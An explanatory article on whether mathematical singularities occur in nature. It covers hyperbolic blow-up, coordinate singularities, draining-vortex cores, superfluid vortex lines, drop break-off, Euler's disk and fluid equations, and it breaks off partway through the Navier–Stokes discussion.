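# Whether a mathematical singularity can be physically reached or observed

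## What a singularity in an equation is

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an equation gives an infinite or undefined value, or a point beyond which its solution does not continue. Singularities are common in physics. The usual formula for the speed of water circling a drain gives an infinite speed at the centre, and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite curvature of space and time at the centre of a black hole. Some growth formulas reach infinity on a particular date. Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the word for a "technological singularity", a supposed future point when technical progress becomes extremely fast or impossible to foresee. A singularity in an equation does not by itself mean that the same thing happens in the world.

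### Growth without limit

The simplest example is the formula 1/r, where r is the distance in metres from some centre. The formula gives 1 at one metre, 10 at a tenth of a metre, 100 at a hundredth, and a million at a millionth. It grows without limit as r approaches zero, which means exactly that for any number, however large, there is a distance greater than zero inside which the formula exceeds it. For a billion, that distance is a billionth of a metre.

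Each of those values is finite, but the formula has no value at r = 0. If 1/0 equaled some number y, then zero times y would have to equal 1, but zero times any number is zero. Writing "infinity" does not help, because infinity is not a number that obeys ordinary arithmetic. When physicists say that a quantity "is infinite" at a point, they usually mean that it grows without limit as you approach that point.

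### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

With time in place of distance, the same formula becomes 1/(T − t), where t is the present time and T is a fixed date. The table compares it, for T = 10 years, with an exponential, which grows by the same percentage every year. Both start at 0.1 and double in the first five years.

| Year t | Exponential, doubling every 5 years | 1/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|
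| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 7.5 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 0.39 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 0.40 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.40 | undefined |
| 11 | 0.46 | −1 |

The exponential becomes enormous (after a thousand years it is a number with 60 digits), but it has a finite value on every date. The other formula has no finite value at 10 years, because each of its doublings takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and the endless series adds up to exactly 10 years. Every doubling of the exponential takes 5 years, so an endless series of them takes forever.

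In *Singularities and Blowups* (1997), the physicist Leo Kadanoff derived exponential and hyperbolic growth from one equation, dx/dt = ax, where x is the growing quantity. If a is constant, x grows exponentially. If a is proportional to x, so that a = cx, the equation becomes dx/dt = cx², and growth is called hyperbolic. In that case 1/x falls at the steady rate c and reaches zero at the time t* = 1/(c·x(0)), where x(0) is the starting value. When 1/x is zero, x is infinite. The solution is x = 1/(c(t* − t)), which turns negative after t* and so makes no sense for a concentration or a population. When a quantity starts out finite and smooth but reaches infinity in a finite time, this is called a blow-up.

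The exponential in the table grows by about 15% a year throughout, while the hyperbolic curve's growth rate rises from 10% a year at the start to 100% a year by year 9. The blog post *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, by the physicist Richard Jones, explains that a constant percentage rate never produces a singularity, so growth that does produce one must have a rising rate. But a rising rate doesn't always produce a singularity. If the rate rises only as the logarithm of the quantity's size, the result is an exponential of an exponential, which is still finite on every date. If the rate rises as any fixed power of the size, even the tenth root, the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date.

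Early in the process these kinds of growth can be hard to tell apart. ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) uses the formula e^(t/(1 + γt)), where e is about 2.718 and γ (gamma) is an adjustable constant. With γ at zero the growth is exponential. With γ positive it levels off, and with γ negative it reaches infinity at t = 1/|γ|. For γ = 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the three curves are at about 2.5, 2.7 and 3.0 when t = 1. Yet the first never passes about 22,000, the second grows without limit, and the third has no value at t = 10.

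### Kinds of singularity

Some undefined points can be repaired. The formula 5x/x has no value at x = 0, where it becomes 0/0, but it equals 5 everywhere else. Setting it to 5 at zero fills the gap without a jump, so mathematicians call the singularity removable. The same repair fails for 1/x. A reader's comment on the website Ask a Mathematician gives the example of setting its value at zero to 17, but the values just to either side of zero would still be far from 17.

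Other singularities come from the way people label places. All the meridians meet at the North Pole, so the pole has no particular longitude. A walker who goes north along the 0° meridian and keeps straight on finds that the longitude jumps to 180° at the pole, although nothing about the ice changes there. The rate at which longitude changes also grows without limit near the pole. A person r metres from the pole who sets off eastward crosses about 57/r degrees of longitude per metre walked, which is roughly half a degree at 100 metres, 57 degrees at one metre and 5,700 degrees, or sixteen times round the pole, at one centimetre. A different grid, such as a square one laid over the polar region, gives the pole ordinary coordinates.

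To tell a fault in the coordinates from a fault in the thing they describe, physicists look for a quantity that is the same in every coordinate system. Sean Carroll's *Lecture Notes on General Relativity* apply this idea to black holes. In the coordinates that physicists first used, the formulas become infinite at the centre and at the event horizon, the surface from inside which no signal can reach the outside. Certain measures of curvature do not depend on the coordinates, and these stay finite at the horizon. The fault there is in the coordinates, as it is at the pole, and better coordinates remove it. At the centre, the same measures grow without limit in any coordinates. Carroll's notes add that a point is singular if the curvature becomes infinite there and the point is within finite reach, but that finite curvature does not rule out a singularity.

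People have made this kind of mistake. According to Backreaction's *What is a singularity?* (2014), a post by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, the infinite quantities at the horizon confused many people until physicists understood that they do not correspond to anything an observer could measure.

Relabelling can also hide a singularity without removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) notes that "time zero" of the Big Bang is a label attached to no event. If cosmologists dated the universe by the logarithm of its age, the label would be minus infinity, and fewer people would imagine a first moment. Similarly, if we measure time by a clock that reads −ln(T − t), the blow-up in 1/(T − t) becomes exponential growth that never ends. But that clock runs faster and faster relative to a wristwatch, which still reaches T after a finite number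 of ticks. The physically relevant clock is the one that keeps pace with physical processes.

Singularities that survive relabelling differ in severity. The one in 1/x is called a pole, and multiplying the formula by x removes the infinity while keeping most of the original information. Multiplying by a power of x cannot remove an essential singularity, such as the one at zero in Hossenfelder's example, e^(−1/x). As x shrinks toward zero from above, the value of this formula falls to zero, and so do its slope, the rate of change of its slope, and so on without end. A curve that had been zero all along would look identical at that point, so no measurement there could show which curve comes next, and a singularity can therefore prevent prediction without anything becoming infinite.

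### Three questions

A singularity in a physical theory raises three questions: whether the equation really diverges (grows without limit), whether a real system reaches the singularity, and whether anyone could observe the place where the infinity should be. People often answer one of these and assume they have answered the others.

Even determining whether an equation has a singularity can be hard. Kadanoff and his colleagues studied equations for bacteria that gather into ever denser clumps because they are attracted to a chemical they produce. Under some conditions, theorems ruled out any singularity, yet every simulation the group ran showed one. Only careful comparison of different numerical methods revealed that the computation had produced the infinities.

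A bouncing ball can reach the moment at which its equation has a singularity without the predicted divergence taking place. Suppose that the first bounce lasts one second and each later bounce lasts half as long as the one before. The equation then fits infinitely many bounces into two seconds, and their frequency grows without limit. But by the twentieth bounce the formula has the ball rising about four trillionths of a metre, which is less than the width of an atom. Long before that, the give in the rubber and the floor has put an end to separate bounces. At the two-second mark the real ball is lying still, in plain view. Here the solution has an obvious continuation past the singularity, but Kadanoff notes that some problems need new physics to go on, and that in others one can say nothing about what follows.

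Newton's laws allow a more extreme singularity, in which particles attracting one another by gravity alone fly off to infinity in a finite time without ever colliding. The mathematician Paul Painlevé conjectured this in 1898, and as *Between Laws and Models* recounts, Xia proved in 1992 that it can happen with five particles. A lighter particle travels back and forth between two pairs of heavy particles, and the particles in each pair orbit each other. With each trip, the pairs move apart faster while the partners within each pair draw closer together, which releases the energy. The lighter particle makes infinitely many trips in that finite time. No real system can do this, because real bodies have a size, which limits how close they can come and how much energy they can release, and because nothing travels faster than light.

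An essay on the PBS website notes that no measuring device can show an infinite value, and that physicists do not know what it would mean to observe one. A gauge that runs off its scale shows only that the quantity is larger than the gauge can register. To "observe a singularity" can therefore only mean to observe the place where the formula puts it, or to measure the quantity as it grows near that place. An expedition can do this at the North Pole, but the event horizon blocks observation of a black hole's centre.

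### The working physicist's diagnosis

Most physicists who find an infinity in a calculation do not conclude that it exists in nature. In a 2012 answer on the site Ask a Mathematician / Ask a Physicist, a physicist gave the usual explanations: someone has made a mistake, the situation never occurs, or the calculation has left out some law or effect. The infinities in the bacteria simulations were mistakes, and the situation described by Xia's five particles never occurs.

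Many of the other singularities arise from an omitted effect, which is something real that the equation leaves out and that matters near the singularity. Newton's force of gravity is proportional to 1/r², and telescoper (2022), a cosmologist's blog, uses it as a simple example of a singularity, since the force would be infinite at zero separation. If all the Earth's mass is treated as sitting at its centre, the formula correctly gives an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared at the surface, but it gives about 400 million one kilometre from the centre. The omitted effect here is the spread of the Earth's mass. Someone deep inside the Earth feels a net pull only from the material closer to the centre, so the real force falls to zero at the centre. The Earth's surface is the cut-off, where the omitted effect becomes important and the singular formula stops being true. Everything outside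 the surface is the formula's regime of validity, the range of conditions in which it is accurate enough to rely on.

A cut-off can also be a length of time. PBS mentions a billiard ball rebounding from a perfectly hard wall. If a 170-gram ball hits the wall at two metres per second and leaves at the same speed, it has to reverse direction instantly, which takes an infinite force. If the wall and the ball give a little, so that the contact lasts a thousandth of a second, the average force is 680 newtons, about the weight of an adult.

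This diagnosis is only a rule of thumb. It rests on cases in which physicists already know the omitted effect, and those are naturally the cases that come to mind. One of the site's examples is less settled than it looks. The energy of an electron's electric field beyond a distance R is proportional to 1/R, so it grows without limit as R shrinks. The site answers that quantum mechanics smears the electron out, so nothing can come infinitely close to it. But Jones still lists the electron's energy among the quantities for which present theories give infinite answers, and only suspects that some graininess at very small scales will remove the infinity.

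The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many physicists take the singularities of general relativity as a sign that the theory is breaking down, while others are inclined to accept them as a surprising but consistent feature of the world. Nobody can yet identify an effect that the theory omits, as one can with the Earth or the billiard ball. Observation can't settle the matter either. Ask a Mathematician says that a black hole's singularity, unlike the one over the drain in a sink, "can't be observed", and its physicist suspects that either some unknown law prevents the singularity or it exists where it can never affect anything outside.

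## Why the speed in a draining vortex does not become infinite

Water circling a drain speeds up as it moves inward. According to the usual formula, its speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, so the formula has a singularity there. In a real tank, the formula stops applying millimetres from the centre, where air replaces the water or friction limits its speed. The speed at that distance is still a few metres per second or less.

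### Where the formula comes from

A small parcel of water with mass m, circling at distance r from the centre with speed v, has angular momentum mvr. Only a push along its circle, forward or backward, can change that. In a round tank, water pressure pushes the parcel only toward or away from the centre, so if friction is negligible, v times r stays the same as the parcel drifts inward. Its speed is therefore v = c/r, where the constant c depends on how fast the water was turning initially. *The Flow of Dry Water*, in The Feynman Lectures on Physics, compares this to a skater pulling in her arms.

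MIT OpenCourseWare's *GFDIII* (2008) describes a class experiment that shows the effect. Water enters a tank about 40 cm across at its outer edge and leaves through a hole in the middle of the floor. The water flows straight toward the hole when the tank is still, but swirls vigorously when the tank rotates on a turntable.

Physicists measure the strength of a vortex by its circulation, which is the average speed along a closed loop multiplied by the loop's length. For a circle of radius r around the drain, this is 2πr × c/r = 2πc. The r cancels, so the circulation is the same around every circle, however small.

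If the water moves at 0.1 m/s at 10 cm from the centre, then c in the formula v = c/r is 0.01 m²/s, and the formula gives 1 m/s at 1 cm and 10 m/s at 1 mm. At about 7 micrometres it gives 1,480 m/s, the speed of sound in water. The formula has certainly failed at that distance, because its derivation treats the water's density as constant, which is safe only well below the speed of sound. Other effects that the derivation omits matter much farther from the centre.

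### Air in the centre

The surface of the water dips toward the centre. Bernoulli's theorem, which expresses the conservation of energy in a steady flow without friction, implies that water moving at speed v has a surface lower by v²/2g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. This is the height an object must fall to reach the same speed. In the example, the dip is half a millimetre deep at 10 cm from the centre and 5 cm deep at 1 cm from the centre.

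If the tank is 10 cm deep, the surface meets the floor about 7 mm from the centre, where the water is moving at 1.4 m/s. Closer in there is only air, which is why, as Ask a Mathematician explains, the water never spins infinitely fast. The 7 mm figure is an estimate, because the formula for the surface is reliable only well outside that radius, as *On the analogy between black holes and bathtub vortices* (2020) points out.

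A stronger vortex has the same maximum speed, because the depth of the water sets the limit. Doubling c doubles the width of the hole, but the speed where the surface meets the floor is still 1.4 m/s, the speed of an object that has fallen 10 cm.

### Low pressure under water

Air can't get in if the vortex is in a closed vessel full of water. The pressure then falls toward the centre by half the density times the square of the speed. The drop is 500 pascals at 1 m/s and 50,000 at 10 m/s, about half of atmospheric pressure. At about 14 m/s it nearly equals the full atmospheric pressure of 101,000 pascals, and the water can begin to boil without being heated, which is called cavitation. In the example, this could begin about 0.7 mm from the centre, and a column of vapour would form where the formula predicts the fastest water.

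Higher pressure only moves this cut-off closer to the centre. Ten metres down, where the pressure is about twice as high, cavitation could begin at about 20 m/s, the speed the formula gives half a millimetre from the centre. But friction often limits the speed before the pressure gets that low.

### Friction and the vortex core

Viscosity is the friction between neighbouring layers of a fluid that move at different speeds. In a vortex, it passes angular momentum outward from each ring of water to the next. Where v = c/r, every ring passes on exactly as much as it receives, so friction leaves the speeds unchanged. However, this balance requires a source of angular momentum for the innermost ring.

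In *Whirls and vortices*, a draft textbook chapter, Lautrup (2002) first describes a vortex driven by a solid rod turning at its centre. The water outside the rod follows c/r exactly, because the motor turning the rod makes up for friction. If water replaces the rod, friction slows the centre, and this slowed region, called the vortex core, grows. Starting from a perfect c/r vortex, Lautrup's formula gives a core radius of √(4νt) after time t, where ν is the viscosity divided by the density, about one millionth of a square metre per second for water. The radius is therefore 2 mm after one second and 15 mm after a minute. Even if a vortex began with infinite speed at its centre, friction would make the speed finite at once.

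The simplest description of a vortex with a core is the Rankine vortex. Inside a radius r₀, the water turns like a solid disc, with a speed proportional to the distance r from the centre. Outside it, the speed is c/r, where c is a constant. The speed is therefore zero at the centre and greatest at the edge of the core, where it is c/r₀. A floating speck outside the core circles the drain but keeps pointing the same way, while a speck inside the core also spins.

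The Rankine vortex doesn't predict the size of the core, which has to be measured. Its speed also has a sharp corner at r₀, where the friction would jump from zero to a large value. Lautrup notes that this jump violates Newton's third law, because the water on either side of the boundary would not exert equal and opposite forces on each other.

The Burgers vortex has neither problem. It is an exact solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for a fluid with viscosity, and it includes a steady inflow that keeps the core from growing. Water moves inward and leaves along the axis, which stretches the vortex lengthwise. The rate of stretching is α (alpha). If α is 1 per second, the speed along the axis rises by 1 m/s for each metre of length. The speed around the centre is

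v = (c/r)(1 − exp(−αr²/4ν)).

Far from the centre, the exponential is almost zero, so v ≈ c/r. Close to the centre, the bracket is almost equal to αr²/4ν, and multiplying it by c/r gives v ≈ (cα/4ν)r, so the fluid there rotates like a solid body.

The changeover happens at a radius of about √(4ν/α), which is 2 mm if α is 1 per second. The table compares the three formulas for c = 0.01 m²/s, with a Rankine core of 2 mm.

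| Distance from centre | c/r | Rankine | Burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 1 cm | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 5 mm | 2 m/s | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 2 mm | 5 m/s | 5 m/s | 3.2 m/s |
| 1 mm | 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| 0.1 mm | 100 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The peak speed in the Burgers vortex is about 3.2 m/s, just outside 2 mm. The core turns about 400 times a second.

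A stronger inflow narrows the core but can't eliminate it. Lautrup compares the effects of inflow and friction using the ratio r|vᵣ|/ν, where r is the distance from the centre, vᵣ is the inward speed and ν is the kinematic viscosity. In this example the ratio is 5,000 at 10 cm, 2 at the edge of the core and 0.005 at a tenth of a millimetre. However strong the inflow is farther out, friction has the greater effect close enough to the centre. The argument assumes that the inward speed falls to zero at the centre, as it does above a drain of ordinary width. It applies to this kind of smooth, steady flow, and mathematicians have proved that solutions to equations with viscosity can still blow up in other circumstances.

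In the example, friction also prevents cavitation. The pressure at the centre is about 17,000 pascals below that of the distant water, which is far too small a drop to boil it. If α were about 6 per second, the pressure would fall low enough for cavitation, even though the water would never move faster than about 8 m/s. The 14 m/s estimate doesn't hold here because it applies only outside the core. Inside the core, the speed falls towards the axis, but the pressure keeps dropping because it must still push the water inward to keep it moving in a circle.

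The same 17,000 pascals would make a dip 1.8 metres deep in an open surface, so a tank 10 cm deep can't hold this Burgers vortex. Air would fill the centre instead. *Stationary bathtub vortices and a critical regime of liquid discharge* states that the Burgers formula suits a bathtub vortex only when the dip is small compared with the depth of the water.

The flow in a household bathtub is probably less orderly. For a tub half a metre deep, Lautrup's formulas imply a core less than a millimetre in radius, but he warns that the water drains so fast that a theory of smooth flow probably doesn't apply. Turbulence mixes fast and slow water more thoroughly than viscosity alone, so it tends to widen the core, and a wider core makes the dip in the surface shallower. In one of Lautrup's examples, a core with a radius of 1 cm turns ten times a second, and the surface dips by only 2.8 cm.

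### Measured bathtub vortices

Measurements far from the centre can't show which of these things happens there. Vortices with the same c have the same speed at any given distance outside their cores, whether the core is 2 mm or 2 cm in radius. *From Dye to Dynamics* (2026), on measuring vortices with dye, explains that researchers can find the circulation from outside the core but need velocities from inside it to measure the core's size directly.

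In *Anatomy of a Bathtub Vortex*, Andersen, Bohr and colleagues (2003) measured the speed of water in a rotating cylinder, with water 10.9 cm deep and a drain hole 1 mm in radius. They pumped the drained water back in to keep the vortex steady. Away from the centre, the water's speed relative to the tank was proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance from the centre. At the smallest distances it was proportional to r, as in a rotating solid body. With the tank turning 12 times a minute, none of the speeds they plotted was above 50 cm/s. Their flow rate implies a c of about 0.0013 m²/s, for which the simple formula, speed = c/r, would give about 130 cm/s at one millimetre.

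When the tank rotated 18 times a minute, the dip in the water's surface became a narrow needle, and the water around it turned about 10,000 times a minute. At about 22 tank rotations a minute, bubbles began to break off the needle's tip. At still higher rates, the air reached all the way through the drain. The same tank thus produced both a core full of water and a core full of air.

The experiment also showed that most of the water moves toward the centre along the floor, rather than spiralling steadily inward at every depth as in the derivation. Friction with the floor slows the lowest layer, about a millimetre thick, so the pressure can push it inward. Much of this water then rises around the drain before it turns and flows down a narrow central channel at about 1 m/s. The 1/r rule still describes the speeds in most of the tank, but it explains little about how the water gets to the drain.

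Surface tension also matters when the dip is narrow. A model without it predicted a dip 70% too deep at 12 turns a minute. In a longer study, *The bathtub vortex in a rotating container* (2006), Andersen, Bohr and colleagues found that the model described the measured speeds and surface shapes well once it included surface tension and the rising water. Physics Today's *Bathtub physics* (2014) shows a later experiment from the same research group, in which a tank 20 cm across turned 40 times a minute and the water near the core turned almost a thousand times faster.

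Larger vortices have wider air cores. Guenadou, Aubert and Descamps (2026), in *Assessment of the Rankine Vortex Model for Modeling the Gas Entrainment*, studied vortices in a water-filled model of a nuclear reactor vessel, about 2.5 metres across. The real reactor would use liquid sodium, and a vortex could draw gas into the reactor core and disturb the nuclear reaction. They added tiny nylon particles to the water and photographed them 2 cm below the surface, in two laser flashes a few thousandths of a second apart. They calculated the water's speed from how far the particles moved between flashes. Each vortex had a particle-free gap 12 to 22 mm wide in the middle, where it held air.

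The air core was narrower than the region that the Rankine model treats as a solid disc, so these vortices had air at the centre and a ring of almost rigidly turning water around it. The model was less accurate for the shape of the surface. Using the measured speeds, it predicted that the surface at the edge of the air core would be only 5 to 15 mm down, but the laser was supposed to be at 20 mm. Guenadou and colleagues suspect that the model may not suit such a complicated vessel, or that there were small errors in the position of the laser. Surface tension had about a twentieth of the effect of gravity and the water's motion, so it can't explain the difference.

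The Burgers formula has also been accurate where its assumptions hold. *Transport of spherical microparticles in a 3D vortex flow* (2025) tracked particles through a small vortex in a mixture of water and glycerol, with no air in the centre. The rotation in the core closely matched the formula.

People can reach and measure the centre of an ordinary draining vortex, and they find either water moving at a finite speed there or no water.

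### Vortices without viscosity

The Burgers core shrinks as viscosity falls. With a hundredth of water's viscosity, the core in the example would have a radius of 0.2 mm and a peak speed of 32 m/s. With no viscosity, the core would vanish and the speed would again become infinite at the center. Physicists can test this with liquid helium. Below 2.17 kelvin, part of it becomes a superfluid, which flows without viscosity, and at 1 kelvin more than 99% of it is superfluid.

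Circulation in superfluid helium comes in thin vortex lines, each carrying a fixed amount equal to Planck's constant divided by the mass of one helium atom, or about 10⁻⁷ m²/s. A strong vortex is therefore a bundle of many lines. *Superfluid drain vortex* (Ruffenach, Galantucci and Barenghi, 2022) describes experiments by Yano and collaborators in which about 10,000 lines gathered above a drain. In the paper's own simulation of a superfluid with no viscosity, the drain pulled the lines together and twisted them, which strengthened the flow down the hole.

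Such a bundle has a core much like that of an ordinary vortex. In an experiment that used draining helium as a model of a black hole, *Black-hole spectroscopy from a giant quantum vortex* (2025) reports about 48,500 lines in the core, packed so densely that they act like a continuous rotating fluid. Measurements don't always reach the core. In a similar experiment, *Rotating Curved Spacetime Signatures from a Giant Quantum Vortex* (2023) reports no speeds closer than 7.6 mm from the centre, so its estimate of the core's radius, about 4 to 6 mm, comes from a model.

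Around each vortex line the speed is again proportional to 1/r, so the formula gives an infinite speed on the line itself. In the simplest theory of a superfluid, no atoms move at that speed because their density falls to zero there. *Tangled vortex lines* (Barenghi, 2022) explains why. The theory describes all the atoms with a single wave. The height of the wave gives their density, and the way its phase (its position in the cycle) changes from place to place gives their speed. The phase runs through one full cycle around a vortex line, so it has no particular value on the line, just as the North Pole has no particular longitude. The wave can be smooth there only if its height, and therefore the density, is zero.

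Here the infinity appears only when physicists translate the wave into a density and a speed; the wave itself has no singularity. The low-density core has a radius of about 0.1 micrometres in the thin, very cold gases that this theory describes accurately.

In liquid helium the core is about a thousand times smaller, roughly the size of an atom, and the formula gives about 160 m/s at its edge. The simple theory is only a rough guide here because the atoms in a liquid interact so strongly. According to Barenghi, the best calculations that include these interactions give a low but nonzero density on the axis, and a speed that falls toward zero inside the core, as in a Rankine vortex, even though there is no viscosity. Experimenters can locate the vortex lines by watching particles of frozen hydrogen caught in them, but the particles are typically about a micrometre across, some ten thousand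 times the radius of the core, so the finite speed at the centre of a single line in helium is still known only from calculation.

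## Fluid singularities that form in time

The formula for a draining vortex has an infinity at the centre at every moment. Other flows start out finite and smooth, and their equations reach an infinity only at a particular time. This happens, for example, whenever a drop breaks off from a tap.

### How a drop breaks off

A drop about to fall from a tap hangs by a neck of liquid. Surface tension, which pulls a liquid's surface tight, squeezes the neck with a pressure of roughly γ/h, where γ is the surface tension and h is the neck's radius. For water, this is 72 pascals when the radius is a millimetre and 72,000 pascals when it is a micrometre. The pressure pushes liquid out of the neck, which thins the neck and raises the pressure further. Eggers and Dupont (1994), in *Drop Formation in a One-Dimensional Approximation of the Navier-Stokes Equation*, point out that the rising pressure has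 less and less liquid to push, so the liquid leaves faster and faster. In the equations, the radius falls to zero in a finite time, and at that moment the pressure and the speed are infinite.

Eggers, in *Theory of Drop Formation*, calculated the last stage of this process. He assumed that close to the break, surface tension, friction and inertia are equally important and gravity hardly matters, and he then checked that the solution agreed with this assumption. The radius at the thinnest point is

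h = 0.03 (γ/η)(t₀ − t),

where η (eta) is the liquid's viscosity and t₀ is the moment of the break. The neck therefore thins at a steady rate until nothing is left. The length of the thin region shrinks more slowly, as the square root of the time left, and the speed of the liquid grows as one over that square root. When the time left falls by a factor of 100, the neck becomes 100 times thinner but only 10 times shorter, and the liquid in it moves 10 times faster.

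The width of the tap and the size of the drop affect where and when the neck breaks, but this law doesn't depend on them. The final shape is the same curve every time, with no adjustable constants. Even a solid particle inside the liquid makes little difference at the end. *Self-similar breakup of a viscous liquid filament with a solid particle* (2026) reports that the size of the particle changed the total time a thread took to break but not the duration of the final stage, in which the neck approached a shape that Eggers had calculated.

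In *A Cascade Structure in a Drop Falling from a Faucet*, Shi, Brenner and Nagel (1994) photographed drops of water, glycerol and mixtures of the two. The viscous drops grew long necks, whose shape closely matched the calculated curve. A thinner neck then sprouted from the first, and a still thinner one from that. The paper's computer simulations indicated that this could go on without end if a small disturbance was always present to start the next neck.

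### The range of the thinning law

The law holds only for necks much thinner than the length η²/(ργ), where ρ (rho) is the density. Eggers calculated this length from the properties of the liquid alone. The table lists it for three liquids at room temperature, along with the rate at which the radius shrinks according to the law.

| Liquid | The liquid's own length | Shrinking speed of the radius |
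|---|---|---|
| Water | 14 nanometres | 2 m/s |
| Glycerol and water, 100 times as viscous as water | 0.13 mm | 2 cm/s |
| Glycerol | 2.5 cm | 1.3 mm/s |

In the mixture, the radius is about 20 nanometres one microsecond before the break, and one nanometre 50 nanoseconds before it. In water, the law applies over almost no range of radii, because its upper limit is already close to the size of molecules. Friction has little effect on a water neck of visible size, and the neck's radius follows a different singular law, in which it is proportional to the 2/3 power of the time left.

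In glycerol, friction is at first so strong that inertia doesn't matter. The radius still shrinks steadily, but with a factor of 0.07 instead of 0.03. *The role of self-similarity in singularities of PDE's* (2008) notes that this description works only over a finite range of sizes. As the neck thins, the liquid speeds up until its inertia becomes important, and the radius then follows the 0.03 law.

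Every version of the law fails when the neck is about a nanometre thick, because the ripples on the liquid's surface are then as large as the neck itself. The constant motion of the liquid's molecules causes these ripples, which have a size of about √(kT/γ), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Eggers, in *Dynamics of nanojets*, puts this size at about a nanometre for most liquids at room temperature.

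The ripples speed up the break. A random bulge makes part of the neck heavier, so it responds more slowly to the next push, while a random constriction makes it lighter and quicker to respond. On average this thins the neck, and near the end the effect is stronger than surface tension. Eggers calculated that the radius is then most likely to follow (t₀ − t)^0.418, so the thinning accelerates. The neck also becomes symmetrical, and small extra drops rarely form between the large ones. Moseler and Landman had found the same changes in a simulation of individual propane molecules leaving a nozzle six nanometres wide. *Effects of thermal fluctuations in the fragmentation of a nano-ligament* (2018) describes an experiment in which the main cause of thinning changed from surface tension to random fluctuations as the neck approached the size of the ripples.

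This new law also has a singularity at t₀, where the radius still reaches zero and the rate of thinning, constant in the old law, becomes infinite. The thinning ends because the neck runs out of molecules, and Eggers expects the last of it to evaporate.

The radius of a real neck does reach zero, in the sense that the drop comes off, but the speed doesn't become infinite. For the mixture in the table, Eggers's formulas give a speed on the order of 100 metres per second when the neck is a nanometre thick. The formulas describe a real liquid well from a fraction of a micrometre down to about a nanometre, even though they give an infinite speed at the moment the neck breaks.

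What happens after the break is also predictable. Eggers found that the fluid equations have exactly one continuation, in which two separate pieces of liquid recoil from each other. PBS says instead that the equations can't predict anything past the singularity in a dripping tap, and that one would need atomic physics to go further. But by the time molecules matter, they affect only a tiny region. The liquid farther away has hardly moved, and its shape determines how the two ends pull back. Two liquids with the same density, viscosity and surface tension should therefore break in the same way on any visible scale, whatever their molecules do in the last few nanoseconds.

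### A spinning disk

A coin spun on a table follows another singular law, whose effect one can see and hear. As the coin tips over, it rolls around on its rim, and the contact point circles faster and faster until the coin suddenly stops. For a thin disk of radius a, tilted at a small angle α (alpha) to the table, the contact point circles at a rate Ω given by Ω² = 4g/(aα), where g is the acceleration of gravity. As the angle falls to zero, this rate becomes infinite.

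In *Euler's disk and its finite-time singularity* (2000), the mathematician Keith Moffatt attributed the disk's energy loss to friction in the thin layer of air between the disk and the table. In his model, the angle is proportional to the cube root of the time left, and the circling rate to the time left raised to the power −1/6. Other physicists disagreed. Van den Engh, Nelson and Roach found that removing the air made little difference to how long a disk kept rolling, and Easwar, Rouyer and Menon concluded from high-speed video that most of the energy is lost to rolling friction with the table.

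The dispute affects how fast the rate grows, but the formula diverges either way. If the disk loses the same energy in each circuit, as in the simplest model of rolling friction, the rate grows as the time left to the power −1/3. Air drag might still dominate at the end, because it grows much faster than rolling friction as the gap closes. Moffatt's formula has to fail in the last hundredth of a second or less, when the disk would need to fall faster than gravity can pull it. By then, the contact point of a heavy toy disk 7.5 cm across is circling about a hundred times a second.

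### Whether the explanation needs the infinity

Philosophers disagree about what the breaking drop shows. In *Critical phenomena and breaking drops* (2005), Robert Batterman argues that the singularity is essential to the explanation, even though no real drop reaches it. A simulation of every molecule in one drop would explain why that drop broke as it did, but not why drops of different liquids, from different taps, all break in the same shape. To explain that, Batterman says, physicists have to treat the liquid as continuous and study the singularity, because the shared shape comes from how the equations behave there.

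John Norton, in *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), and Jeremy Butterfield, in *Less is Different* (2011), reject this kind of argument. They mostly discuss other cases, such as boiling, where the usual theory assumes infinitely many molecules. Norton distinguishes an approximation, which is a slightly inaccurate description of the real system, from an idealisation, which is a different, imaginary system. He argues that physicists often need only the approximation. Butterfield argues that the behaviour already appears in finite systems, before the limit is reached. For a drop, this means that the finite neck explains the shared shape. The neck is much smaller than the tap and much larger than a molecule, so the details of neither can affect its shape.

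Eggers's calculation partly supports each side. He found the shape by letting the time left before break-up go to zero, where his simplified equations become exact. But the result is accurate only while the neck still has some thickness, and it fails as the neck approaches zero thickness. A real neck a nanometre thick has a different, symmetrical shape. Drops therefore behave alike over a range of sizes above the cut-off, which supports Norton and Butterfield's view of what explains the similarity. Batterman is still right that a record of every molecule would leave out the reason drops behave alike.

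### The equations of fluid motion

With the drop, the neck itself disappears at the singularity. Mathematicians have long asked whether a fluid with no surface to break, filling all of space, could also reach an infinite speed. The simplest equations for such a fluid are the Euler equations, which leave out friction:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, and f is any applied force per kilogram, such as the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves, so the equation is Newton's second law, with pressure differences and applied forces accelerating the fluid. The second equation means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out, which keeps the density constant.

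The Navier–Stokes equations add friction, with ν (nu) again standing for the viscosity divided by the density:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0.

The new term, νΔu, pulls the velocity at each point toward the average velocity around it.

The term (u·∇)u suggests a blow-up because it contains the velocity multiplied by itself, much like the x² in the equation for hyperbolic growth. The reason to doubt a blow-up was that friction acts fastest on small features. It smooths out a feature of width L in a time of about L²/ν, which in water is one second for a millimetre and a millionth of a second for a micrometre. The flow itself takes a time of about L/u to change such a feature. The ratio of the first time to the second is uL/ν, and if this becomes small, friction smooths out the feature before the flow can change it much. So as a fast region shrinks to a hundredth of its width, its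 speed must increase about 100 times, or friction will stop it.

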